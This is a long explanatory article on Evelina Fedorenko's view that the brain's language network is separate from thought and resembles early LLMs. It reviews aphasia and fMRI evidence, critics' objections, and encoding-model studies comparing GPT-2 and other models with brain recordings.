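# Evelina Fedorenko's comparison of the human language network with large language models

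## What Fedorenko claims and the brain network it concerns

Evelina Fedorenko, a cognitive neuroscientist at MIT, argues that the human brain has a specialised system for language and that we do not use this system to think. When she began her research, she expected to find that language was a core part of high-level thought.

She has compared this system to a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word piece. In a December 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, the interviewer asked whether she meant that there is essentially an LLM inside everyone's brain. "Pretty much," she answered, adding that in many respects the system resembles "early LLMs", models that pick up the patterns of a language and the links between its words. Early LLMs are models of the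 generation of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and trained only to predict text. Her comparison does not extend to the models behind current chatbots, which get further training in following instructions and often in working through problems step by step.

According to Quanta Magazine, an LLM strings words into plausible patterns, whereas the human language network translates between speech, writing or signs and meanings held in other parts of the brain. Those parts include systems for remembering past events and for social understanding, which LLMs lack, by the magazine's account. Gathered together, the network's tissue would be about the size of a strawberry. Fedorenko describes the network as "a set of pointers" to meanings, with thinking happening outside it.

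Researchers who compare people with LLMs often distinguish formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as how to make a verb agree with its subject. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, such as diagnosing a patient, and it draws on reasoning, world knowledge and social understanding. In these terms, Fedorenko claims that the brain's language system handles formal competence, while most of functional competence depends on other parts of the brain.

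### Where the network lies and how to find it

What Fedorenko calls the language network is a set of connected brain areas, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond when a person understands or produces language and hardly at all during other mental tasks. The fullest description is a 2024 review by Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, *The language network as a natural kind*. Three of the core areas lie on the outer side of the left frontal lobe and two run along the side of the left temporal lobe. They all respond to spoken, written and signed language. They are also all sensitive to both word meanings and how words combine, contrary to older proposals that grammar has its own centre. In some people the network is on the right or on both sides, with no effect on how well they use language.

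The exact positions of the language areas differ from person to person, which misled earlier researchers. The New York Times (2024) reports that when Fedorenko started this work in 2009, published studies had found the same regions active in language, reasoning and arithmetic. Those studies averaged the scans of all their volunteers. If one person's language area lies where another person's problem-solving area lies, the average shows a single region that seems to handle both language and problem-solving.

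A functional localizer avoids the problem by finding the network separately in each brain. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, describe the version that Fedorenko's laboratory uses:

1. The person lies in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, and reads sequences of twelve items, one every 450 milliseconds. Some sequences are sentences. Others are strings of pronounceable nonwords, along the lines of "u bizby acworrily mape las pome".
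2. For each voxel, a cube of tissue two millimetres on a side, the researchers subtract the response to nonwords from the response to sentences. Both conditions involve reading, so the subtraction removes most of the activity that comes from seeing letters. What remains reflects looking up words and building sentences.
3. The researchers lay a set of search zones over the brain, which mark where these responses tend to fall across hundreds of people. Within each zone they keep the tenth of the voxels that show the largest difference in this particular person.
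4. They choose the voxels from one six-minute run and measure their response in another, so that chance noise cannot inflate the result. They can then give the same person sums or puzzles and see what those voxels do.

A voxel selected for preferring sentences to nonwords could still respond strongly to arithmetic, so experiments must test whether it is selective for language. The network also does not seem to be a product of one task. Contrasts such as normal against backwards speech pick out the same areas, and Braga, DiNicola and colleagues (2020), in *Situating the left-lateralized language network*, recovered a matching network from patterns of correlated activity alone. Measured selectivity depends heavily on whether voxels are chosen separately for each person. When Wolna and colleagues treated whole regions of a standard anatomical atlas as their units, 11 regions looked selective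 for language. When they picked out each person's own voxels within the same atlas, 20 did, and the selectivity was two to three times higher.

Many textbooks place language in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, but Fedorenko does not count it as part of the network. She thinks it plans the movements of speech, using input from the language network. She told Quanta Magazine that it would be just as active if she were speaking nonsense words. She acknowledges that the area is "incredibly controversial", and some of the dispute is over names. Researchers have drawn Broca's area in different places, and the region usually given that name contains, or lies right beside, areas that the localizer identifies.

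### The evidence that language and thought are separate

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, present two lines of evidence. The first comes from people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Some can no longer understand words or sentences but can still do mathematics, reason about cause and effect, find their way around and work out what another person believes. Fedorenko told MIT News that if language supplied the representations we reason with, destroying the language system should damage thinking too, "and it really doesn't."

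The other line of evidence comes from brain scans of healthy people. Once a localizer has found a person's language network, the network shows little or no response while that person does arithmetic, solves logic puzzles, reads computer code or thinks about someone else's state of mind. According to the review by Fedorenko and colleagues, the network responds at least twice as strongly to language as to any nonlinguistic task in their comparison. Other networks respond to these nonlinguistic tasks. The multiple demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes of both hemispheres, is active during many kinds of difficult problems, and the theory of mind network is active when people reason about what others think.

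Fedorenko's argument needs both brain scans and studies of people with aphasia, because a scan shows that an area is active during a task, not that the task depends on it. For instance, the language network responds to some degree when healthy people judge the meaning of pictured events, which on its own would count against her view. But people with severe aphasia perform normally on the same task, so the task cannot depend on that response.

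Fedorenko and colleagues add that good language does not guarantee good reasoning. They point to genetic conditions such as Williams syndrome, in which people have an intellectual disability but near-typical language.

The rest of the 2024 paper argues that language is for communication rather than thinking. Frequent words tend to be short, which saves effort. Languages also tend to keep related words near each other. In a comparison of 37 languages, linked words were closer together than in scrambled versions of the same sentences. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long held that ambiguity shows language is poorly designed for communication. The paper replies that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows, and that thoughts do not seem ambiguous in this way. This half of the case is weaker, as the paper partly concedes, because some of these properties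 may have other explanations. In a direct reply, *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts and serves mainly for communicating with oneself.

### The 2026 study of logical reasoning

Formal logic looked like the hardest case for Fedorenko's view, because the parts of a logical argument nest inside one another much as the parts of a sentence do. Kean, Fung and colleagues, including Fedorenko, tested this case with both kinds of evidence in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, published in July 2026.

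The researchers worked with two men, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, who had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal areas. Both scored at or near chance on tests of grammar and had marked difficulty telling who did what to whom in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". In the rule-finding task, they saw one list of numbers turn into another, for example 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from a comparison group of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. According to the McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language*, the patients could also use gestures or a sketch to convey the rules they had found.

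The pattern task, part of a standard intelligence test, involved picking the shape that completes a grid. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26, which put them 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

The scanning half of the study involved 29 healthy adults, and between 17 and 23 of them did each task. The table gives Kean and colleagues' estimates of how much more the language network responded to the harder condition of each task, in percent signal change.

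| Comparison | Extra response | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences over nonwords | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule over applying one | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard over easy syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard over easy patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Each syllogism had a premise such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow", followed by a fact and a conclusion to judge. The syllogisms activated the language network, since people had to read them, but harder deductions activated it no more than easy ones. Rule-finding, however, had a statistically reliable effect on the network, so the paper's summary that the network "is not engaged" is a little too strong. But this effect was about a sixth the size of the language effect, and the total response during rule-finding was no higher than the response to reading nonwords. The patients' scores also suggest that people can find rules without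 the language network.

Reasoning activated brain areas outside the language network. Finding rules and solving patterns engaged the multiple demand network, but syllogisms engaged a different set of frontal and parietal areas.

Two patients is a small number, but few people have language damage this severe, and one clear case of good reasoning without grammar is enough to show that it is possible. The evidence does not isolate deduction, because the patients could not attempt the syllogisms, which are made of words, and the pattern task mixes deduction with guessing at rules. Kean and colleagues accept that pure deduction without words still needs to be tested.

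### Seventeen further regions

A week earlier, another paper from the laboratory had made the network look less compact. Wolna and colleagues searched whole-brain localizer data from 772 people and found 17 regions, beyond the core areas and their right-hemisphere counterparts, that respond to both written and spoken language. Seven are in the cortex, including the tips of the temporal lobes and the middle of the frontal lobes. Five are in the cerebellum, and the other five are the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides and the left thalamus.

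Press coverage has muddled their size. In *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought*, Trafton (2026) puts the 17 regions at about 5 percent of the brain's volume. The paper's own estimate is lower, at 22.1 cubic centimetres on average, or about 3.5 percent of the grey matter. That figure instead covers the ten core areas of both hemispheres and ten of the new regions in the cortex and cerebellum, but not the hippocampus or amygdala. The five core areas on the left account for 15.2 cubic centimetres and their counterparts on the right for 3.6, so the ten new regions add only about 3.

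The discovery adds regions to the known network but does not overturn the claim of separation. Fourteen of the 17 regions responded more to language than to a demanding memory task in which people tracked flashing squares on a grid. But that was the only nonlinguistic task the researchers used in this study, and they say some of the regions may turn out to respond to other things, such as music or the meaning of pictures. The strong evidence for separation concerns the core network, and nobody yet knows what the new regions contribute.

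### Objections from Dove and Lupyan

Guy Dove, a philosopher at the University of Louisville, told The New York Times that Fedorenko and her colleagues go too far in excluding language from complex thought. He said that thought does not require language but that language "can be an enhancement", and that people thinking about democracy might rehearse conversations about it. His view is closer to Fedorenko's than it sounds, because she and her colleagues accept that words can help, for instance by compressing the sight of nine objects into "nine". They add that the numeral 9 does this too, and that mathematical reasoning does not engage the language network. But they deny that any kind of thought tested so far, at least in adults, requires words or grammar.

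Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, disagrees more broadly. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, accept that language and other tasks use different brain areas, but deny that this makes thought independent of language, since one system can shape another from outside. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding other minds. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers. In experiments, people learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and interfering with language makes it harder to learn rules. Lupyan et al. likewise argue that an LLM may well use different mechanisms for grammar and for medical diagnosis, but that this would not show that its diagnoses are independent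 of language. They therefore reject the division between formal and functional competence in a 2024 paper by the linguist Kyle Mahowald and colleagues.

They also read the aphasia evidence differently. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, describe people with aphasia who did poorly on a nonverbal pattern test, especially on items that required relating several features. Kean and colleagues answer that a stroke can cross the borders between brain systems, so damage to language areas often comes with damage to nearby reasoning areas. That seems right for adults. Damage to nearby areas can explain why a group of patients does worse on average, but if reasoning needs language, it is hard to explain why S.A. and G.S. did better than most people their age on the same kind of puzzle. Kean and colleagues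 also doubt the interference experiments, many of which have people repeat syllables, a task that occupies the areas for hearing and articulating speech, not the language network.

The role of language in children's thinking is less settled, and the logic study does not address it. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that growing up without language is harmful and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they attribute this to missed information, since children learn much about the world from what people tell them. They note that children without language can still learn mathematics and acquire a rich knowledge of the world. Lupyan thinks these children miss more than information, because words provide ready-made abstractions that few people could invent alone.

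Many readers will object that they can hear themselves thinking in words. Fedorenko replies in Nautilus' *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026) that a fair number of people report no inner speech at all, so it cannot be critical for complex thought. This doesn't settle whether inner speech contributes to thinking in people who have it, and she calls its role in them an open subject of research.

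Nautilus also asked her about Aboriginal Australian communities that describe positions by compass direction instead of left and right, and that reportedly think about space and time in the same way. She replied that many people confuse language with culture, and that culture is what strongly affects how people think. Her 2024 paper describes language as the main vehicle of culture, through which each generation passes its knowledge to the next, and expresses doubt that our species could have succeeded without it. Lupyan could accept nearly all of that, but he would add that concepts people have learned through words keep shaping their thought even when the language network is quiet.

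## What the language network does with a sentence

Even if thinking happens elsewhere, the language network has to turn a string of words into something the rest of the brain can use. In Fedorenko's account, it does this using form-to-meaning mappings, which are stored links between a piece of language and what it stands for. The piece can be a single word, such as "freezer", or a longer pattern that linguists call a construction. In "the more you read, the more you know", the frame "the more..., the more..." has its own meaning, whatever words fill it. People learn these mappings along with rules for combining them, and keep updating the mappings throughout their lives.

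In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Fedorenko described comprehension roughly as follows:

1. Perceptual areas turn sound or light into a sequence of words. One area specialises in speech sounds and another in the shapes of letters. According to the 2024 review by Fedorenko and colleagues, both respond about as strongly to nonwords as to real words, so neither seems to deal with meaning.
2. The language network picks out familiar chunks in the sequence and works out how they fit together.
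3. The chunks act as pointers to meanings in other parts of the brain, which can use them to update what the person knows or to decide what to do.

Producing a sentence works in the opposite direction from understanding one. A speaker starts with a "fuzzy thought", in Fedorenko's words, and searches a store of words and constructions for ones that express it. The language network puts these in order, Broca's area plans the movements of speech, and the motor cortex carries them out. Researchers know less about how the brain plans the movements for writing and signing.

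### What "shallow" means

Fedorenko told Quanta Magazine that the language network is "a pretty shallow system", though she did not want to call it "dumb". *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, defines shallow understanding as building a representation of a sentence solely from knowledge of how people use words. Deep understanding means building a mental model of the people, objects and places that the sentence describes, using world knowledge, memories or the senses.

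A shallow representation is still abstract, in that it stays much the same when a speaker rephrases or translates the sentence. A study of brain responses across 21 languages supports this. The representation counts as shallow because it could be learned from text alone. Someone could learn that "lemon" goes with "sour", for example, without ever having tasted a lemon.

The best-known evidence involves sentences like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, made nonsense versions of 192 ordinary sentences. They replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a word of the same grammatical type from elsewhere in the set. In 21 people, the language network's response to the nonsense was about 97 percent of its response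 to the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Presenting the original sentences backwards cut the response to about 67 percent.

The network's activity therefore depends heavily on grammar and hardly at all on whether a sentence is plausible. People do notice the difference, since they read the nonsense more slowly in a separate test. Kauf and colleagues found small effects of plausibility outside the language network, where parts of the multiple demand network responded slightly more to nonsense. Plausible sentences produced slightly more activity in areas resembling the default mode network, which is most active at rest and helps people follow long stretches of a story. But these results compare average response strengths. Two sentences can produce equally strong responses with different patterns, so plausibility could still affect the pattern of activity in the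 language network.

Kauf and colleagues argue against a "shallow" view of language processing, by which they mean guessing at meaning from neighbouring words without working out the grammar. This doesn't conflict with Fedorenko's use of "shallow", which refers to the limited meaning the network arrives at. She thinks the network analyses grammar thoroughly.

The network also processes only a short stretch of language at a time, "maybe eight to 10 words, max" by Fedorenko's estimate. One sign of this is that it responds as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a connected passage, although only the passage requires a reader to link one sentence to the next. The default mode network, by contrast, can connect information over minutes.

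Finally, people can lose most of the network and keep their knowledge of the world. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) tested two men with severe aphasia. One was apparently the same S.A. who took part in the later logic study. The men looked at drawings of events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal or the reverse, and judged whether each was plausible. They then judged whether sentences matched the same drawings.

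| Percent correct | S.A. | P.R. | Healthy people of similar age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the event plausible? | 91.0 | 84.6 | 95.7 |
| Does the sentence match? | 60.8 | 46.4 | 98.3 |

Guessing would give 50 percent on either task. Both men clearly knew who usually arrests whom, though P.R. was somewhat affected, with a plausibility score three standard deviations below the healthy average.

### Passing meaning to other brain systems

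A network with these limits cannot provide a full understanding of a story or a conversation. Casto and colleagues propose that it exports information to other brain systems, which build a fuller model of what the words describe. Psychologists have argued for decades that readers build such models, and many have suggested that understanding words draws on the senses and the motor system. Casto and colleagues add a way to test these ideas, using functional localizers to check which systems become active.

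One example in the 2024 review is the sentence "She thought that the ice cream was on the table." The language network links "thought" to the idea of believing and works out that the rest of the sentence is what she believed. According to the exportation hypothesis, this information then goes to the theory of mind network, especially an area where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet. There the reader builds a model of her belief. A reader who knows that someone has moved the ice cream to the freezer can then predict that she will look on the table. "The ice cream was on the table" would also engage the language network, but the theory of mind network should respond little because the sentence mentions nobody's thoughts.

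How the information gets there is unknown. Casto and colleagues describe two possibilities:

- **Routing:** the language network, or a region that mediates for it, sends the information selectively. Something about the sentence, perhaps the verb "thought", would direct it to the theory of mind network.
- **Broadcasting:** the language network sends everything to all the other systems, and each one determines whether to process it further. The areas that deal with physical objects would receive the ice cream sentence as well.

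Telling these apart would require recordings that are precise in both space and time and cover much of the brain, which no single current method can provide. Information probably also flows back into the language network during comprehension, because what people see and already know affects how they interpret a sentence.

Exportation may not happen every time. Casto and colleagues expect it to be more likely when a passage is too long for the network's span and when the listener cares about the subject. They give the example of a doctor explaining the treatments for a disease, which you would care about more after learning that you have it. Rare words, time pressure or a poor command of the language could make exportation less likely, because the network might fail to extract a usable meaning. They leave open how much everyday understanding stays shallow.

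### The evidence for exportation

Casto and colleagues set three criteria for good evidence. First, the region should have a specific function, because activity in an area that takes part in many tasks is hard to interpret. Second, researchers should locate the region separately in each person. Third, the region should respond to language above its resting level, ideally about as strongly as it responds to other material. The evidence is weaker if one topic merely suppresses the region less than another does.

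They consider the case clear only for reasoning about minds. The theory of mind network responds strongly when people read about a character's beliefs, but not when they make a logically similar inference about a physical representation. It responds to beliefs even when people have no question to answer, and also to silent films that require thinking about what characters believe. During stories, its activity is partly synchronised with the language network's, which is indirect evidence that information passes between them.

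For other systems the evidence is thinner:

- **Physical reasoning:** frontal and parietal areas respond more to verbal problems about physical events than to ones about social situations. But most research on these areas has used pictures and videos.
- **Places:** early results suggest that areas for recognising scenes and finding one's way respond to paragraphs about places.
- **Movement:** many studies report that words like "kick" activate motor areas. Several of them averaged different people's brains together, and researchers disagree about when this happens and whether understanding depends on it.
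- **Vision:** imagining a face on request activates face areas, but nobody knows whether reading a description of one does. In one study people understood descriptions of motion without activating the brain's visual motion areas.

Even the theory of mind evidence does not prove the full hypothesis that deep understanding requires exportation. As with the language network's response to pictures, activity in an area does not prove that a task depends on it. To show that the theory of mind network is necessary, researchers would need evidence that people with damage to it can follow the words of a story but not the characters' beliefs.

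### GPT-2 and larger models

Casto and colleagues treat GPT-2 as the clearest artificial example of shallow understanding. Whatever it represents about meaning must come from how people use words in text. Small LLMs like it also resemble the language network in some respects and capture aspects of human behaviour, such as how long people take to read words, but they lack people's more sophisticated knowledge and reasoning. Researchers can therefore use them to explore how much understanding can come from word patterns alone.

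Casto and colleagues are interested in larger models as a way to study exportation. They think the closest parallel to the whole brain is an LLM connected to other components, such as a vision model, a physics engine or a program that proves logical statements. They add that LLMs trained only on text can develop specialised parts for language and other tasks without anyone building them in. Researchers can examine such systems directly to see whether they route or broadcast information. Casto and colleagues leave open whether an artificial system needs separate components for deep understanding.

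### How well the word "shallow" fits

The language network seems to respond to meaning even without words, which would be surprising if it dealt only in patterns of words. Ivanova and colleagues found that the network was more active when healthy people judged whether a drawing was plausible than when they judged which way it was moving. The effect was larger for sentences. People might have been describing the drawings to themselves to help with the task. However, *The Language Network Reliably “Tracks” Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli* reports that the network also tracks meaningful material without words, such as silent videos, when people simply watch. Silent description seems unlikely there, because viewers had nothing to gain from it and the effect did not depend on a few moments of high activity.

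These responses are compatible with Fedorenko's view if information also flows towards the language network, as it must when people speak. People who see an event could be preparing the words to describe it, even though they don't need those words to understand it. The scores of the two men with aphasia fit this explanation, but no study has tested it directly.

*Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Fedorenko co-wrote, tested how well vision models predict the language network's responses to sentences. The researchers used encoding models, which are regressions that predict brain responses to a sentence from a model's internal numbers. Those numbers normally come from an LLM that processes the sentence, but the researchers instead generated up to 100 images from each sentence and took the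 numbers from vision models that processed the images. With one image per sentence, LLMs generally predicted the language network's responses better than the vision models did. Averaging over many images improved the vision models' predictions, which sometimes beat those of some LLMs.

Several of these vision models were not trained on language, but the image generator was, so its images might have contained information about the wording. In another dataset, however, ordinary photographs also helped to predict people's responses to matching captions. The result is good evidence that the language network's representations are abstract, but it does not show that they are visual, because text and photographs record the same world and a system could learn similar relationships between things from either.

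Saha and colleagues also had an AI model write 70 paraphrases of each sentence with details that a reader would take for granted, such as maple syrup for "I had a pancake". For sentences from short passages on concrete topics, these paraphrases predicted the network's responses better than the original sentences did. The researchers conclude that the network holds richer meanings than language models do. For 1,000 unconnected six-word sentences, however, the paraphrases did no better than the originals. Each dataset came from only five people. A simpler explanation for the first result is that the added details may have supplied some of the context the LLM lacked, since it received each sentence alone while people had read other sentences on the same topic.

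Even if the network fills in the syrup, it could still be shallow by Casto and colleagues' definition, since pancakes and syrup often appear together in text. But it would then contain a good deal of what most people call knowledge of the world, and calling it "a set of pointers" would understate that. "Shallow" describes where the network's meanings come from better than it describes how much they contain.

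Casto and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between formal and functional competence is "somewhat elusive, especially with respect to meaning". Researchers disagree about which meanings a system can learn from text alone. One study that Casto and colleagues cite found that language models without sensory input struggle to represent how things look, feel or move, while another found that LLMs can predict people's judgements of sensory qualities such as pitch, colour and taste. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the depth of a person's understanding from behaviour. Deep understanding of a sentence without exportation would refute the hypothesis, but nobody can establish whether this has happened until such a measure exists.

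## How closely language models match the language network

Researchers test Fedorenko's comparison with encoding models, the method that Saha and colleagues adapted for images. The first large study, in 2021, produced scores close to the maximum possible. Critics have since traced much of that result to how the researchers split their data and to simple features such as sentence length. But researchers still find a match in later experiments with stricter designs.

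### How an encoding model works

An LLM processes a sentence in successive stages called layers, and each layer represents the sentence as a long list of numbers. An encoding model tests whether those numbers predict the brain's response to the same sentence:

1. People read or listen to sentences while a scanner or electrodes record activity in their language network, which a functional localizer has already found.
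2. Researchers feed the same sentences to the LLM and record the numbers in one layer. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48 layers with 1,600 numbers in each.
3. Using some of the sentences, a regression finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the recorded response.
4. The researchers keep those weights, predict the responses to the remaining sentences and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

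For sentence *i*, the predicted response is

ŷᵢ = w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + wₚxᵢₚ

where the x's are the LLM's numbers for that sentence and the w's are the weights. Most studies use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first part is the prediction error, where yᵢ is the recorded response. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, a regression with 1,600 weights and a few hundred sentences could fit its training data perfectly, including the noise, and then predict the responses to new sentences poorly.

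Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because scanners are noisy and a person's response to the same sentence varies. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, often from how well other people's responses predict a given person's. They usually report brain alignment as the correlation divided by this ceiling.

If a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.30 and the noise ceiling is 0.32, its score is 0.30 / 0.32, or 94 percent. But the share of variance a model explains is the square of the correlation, so this model explains only 9 percent of the variation in the recordings. A perfect model would explain about 10 percent. The high score means that the model predicts most of what anyone could predict from these data, which may be a small part of what the brain is doing.

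### The early results

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which had Fedorenko as one of its senior authors, compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The models ranged from simple lists of word meanings to GPT-2. GPT-2 XL did best overall. It scored close to 100 percent on recordings of people reading short passages in a scanner and of people reading single sentences with electrodes on the brain, but only 32 percent on recordings of people listening to stories about five minutes long.

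The noise ceilings were low, at 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the single sentences and 0.20 for the stories. For comparison, the paper cites a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from single cells in the monkey visual system.

Models that predicted the next word better tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction, which helps it extract meaning efficiently. They also found that GPT-2 XL scored about 51 percent before any training, when its internal settings were still random, and suggested that its architecture was already somewhat brain-like.

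Later evidence on prediction is mixed. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) reports that how well a model predicted text was not a good guide to its brain score. It also reports that an LSTM, an older type of neural network, outperformed a four-layer GPT-2 in most of the language network.

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) set a harder test by using a model to choose sentences that would raise or lower the network's activity in people whose data had not been used to fit it. Fedorenko was again a senior author. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences, and the researchers fitted an encoding model that used GPT-2 XL to predict the average response of the whole left-hemisphere network. Its predictions for held-out sentences correlated with the recordings at 0.38, against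 a noise ceiling of 0.56.

The researchers then used the model to search about 1.8 million sentences. They picked 250 that should produce a strong response, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and 250 that should produce a weak one, such as "We were sitting on the couch." Three new people read these mixed in with the original 1,000. The sentences picked for a strong response produced one 85.7 percent higher than the original sentences did, and those picked for a weak response produced one 97.5 percent lower. When four other people read the sentences in separate blocks for each kind, the effects shrank to 12.9 percent higher and 56.6 percent lower.

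Predictions for individual sentences were less impressive. Across the 1,000 ordinary sentences, they had a correlation of 0.30 with the new people's responses, compared with about 0.39 for a perfect model. A much simpler measure, how improbable a sentence was according to GPT-2 XL, also had a correlation of 0.30, but with responses averaged over ten people, which are less noisy.

Ungrammatical and implausible sentences both produced stronger responses in the language network. The effect of plausibility seems to conflict with the finding by Kauf and colleagues that nonsense sentences produce about the same response as sensible ones.

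### How much simple features explain

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed criticism of the 2021 result. It reanalyses the same three sets of recordings. Idan Blank, one of its senior authors, also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

Feghhi and colleagues first object to how earlier studies divided the data. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. The earlier studies assigned sentences to the fitting and testing sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the fitting set. Feghhi and colleagues built a rival model with no information about language, only about which scans were close together in the same passage. It beat GPT-2 XL on the passages, and it accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one passage experiment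 and 62.7 percent in the other.

They then put each passage entirely in one set or the other. GPT-2 XL now explained about 3 percent of the variance in the recordings, and simple features could account for most of that. The table shows how much of GPT-2 XL's explained variance these features also explained as the researchers added them one by one.

| Features included | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
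|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus a fixed meaning for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Length and position alone accounted for nearly everything the untrained GPT-2 XL could predict, which weakens the idea that its architecture is brain-like. In the electrode data, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 81.6 percent of what the trained model explained. For the stories, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance.

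These results badly weaken the claim that GPT-2 explains nearly everything explainable about the network. The match may still be meaningful, because word meanings are part of language and the language network responds to them. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that they had little data per person and that more data might reveal a bigger gap between LLMs and simple features.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) later addressed part of the criticism in *From Language to Cognition* by testing their models only on stories or topics not used in the fitting. For the passages, this halved the raw scores of trained models. Untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the way the architecture combines words across a sentence. But information about word position was one of the factors that mattered most, so Feghhi and colleagues'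 simpler explanation remains possible.

The 2024 experiment by Tuckute and colleagues is also less vulnerable to alternative explanations. Its 1,000 sentences were all six words long and did not form passages, so neither length nor position in a passage can explain the result. Similarity between neighbouring scans also cannot help a model predict how new people will respond to new sentences. The meanings of individual words might still explain much of the result.

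Parra (2025) found in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* that the match disappears for models with a similar design that learned from protein sequences instead of text. Being a large network is therefore not enough to predict the brain's responses to language. But protein models also lack word meanings, so this result cannot show that LLMs match the brain in anything beyond word meanings.

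### What kind of knowledge matters

If early LLMs resemble the language network because both handle formal competence, the match should appear when a model learns grammar and stop improving as it learns to reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this with eight models from the Pythia family, which learn only by predicting text. They compared each model with five sets of brain recordings at 34 points in its training, which covered about 300 billion tokens (words or word pieces). They measured formal competence with two benchmarks and functional competence with six.

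Brain alignment barely changed over the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply and peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of the way through training. After that it levelled off or declined. Formal competence levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept improving. The rise in alignment followed formal competence significantly more closely than functional competence. Larger models did not reliably match the brain better when the researchers used the same number of units from each model.

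The study also narrows the 2021 claim about prediction. Better next-word prediction was associated with higher alignment only during the first 2 billion or so training tokens. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting text without becoming more like the language network.

This is good support for Fedorenko's choice of early LLMs as the comparison, since most of what a model learns after the basics of language doesn't improve the match. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) adds related evidence from a Pythia model and other LLMs. During training, a gap develops between how well the models predict activity in the left and right hemispheres. The gap grows along with the models' formal competence, not their skill at arithmetic.

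However, a match between learning curves doesn't show which knowledge produces the alignment, because anything a model learns early and then stops improving at would follow the same curve. Knowledge of common word meanings is an obvious candidate, and Feghhi and colleagues' results suggest that it matters a great deal.

The study of 21 languages, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025), also suggests that meaning contributes to the match. Fedorenko and her colleagues, with Fedorenko as senior author, first presented the study at a conference, and the full paper appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* on 23 November 2026, according to *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026). They used 20 multilingual models, which tend to represent a sentence and its translation with similar numbers, so they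 could fit an encoding model on some languages and test it on another.

The researchers began with existing scans of people listening to a short passage in one of 12 languages. Encoding models fitted on 11 languages predicted responses to the twelfth better than chance, even when it came from a different language family. The researchers then scanned speakers of nine more languages, and models fitted on the earlier recordings predicted their responses too. This included models fitted only on English, some of which used data from people who had been reading instead of listening.

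Word length and word frequency did not explain the result, and the researchers found no evidence that similar grammar or sounds did. Transfer worked best with the LLMs that represented translations with the most similar numbers. In a later version, *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses*, the researchers say the shared component "appears to be related to a shared meaning space".

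This result is compatible with the training study. One study stresses grammar and the other meaning, but the language network processes both, and a model can learn both before it can reason well. Neither study tests whether an LLM and the brain combine words into sentence meanings in the same way.

In a 2026 eLife paper using 108 sentences and 30 participants, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki found that LLM representations fail to capture who did what to whom when the words are held constant. "The dog chased the girl" and "The girl chased the dog", for example, use the same words but describe different events. Most sentences in an ordinary experiment use different words, so a model can score well by capturing the general topic without capturing this distinction.

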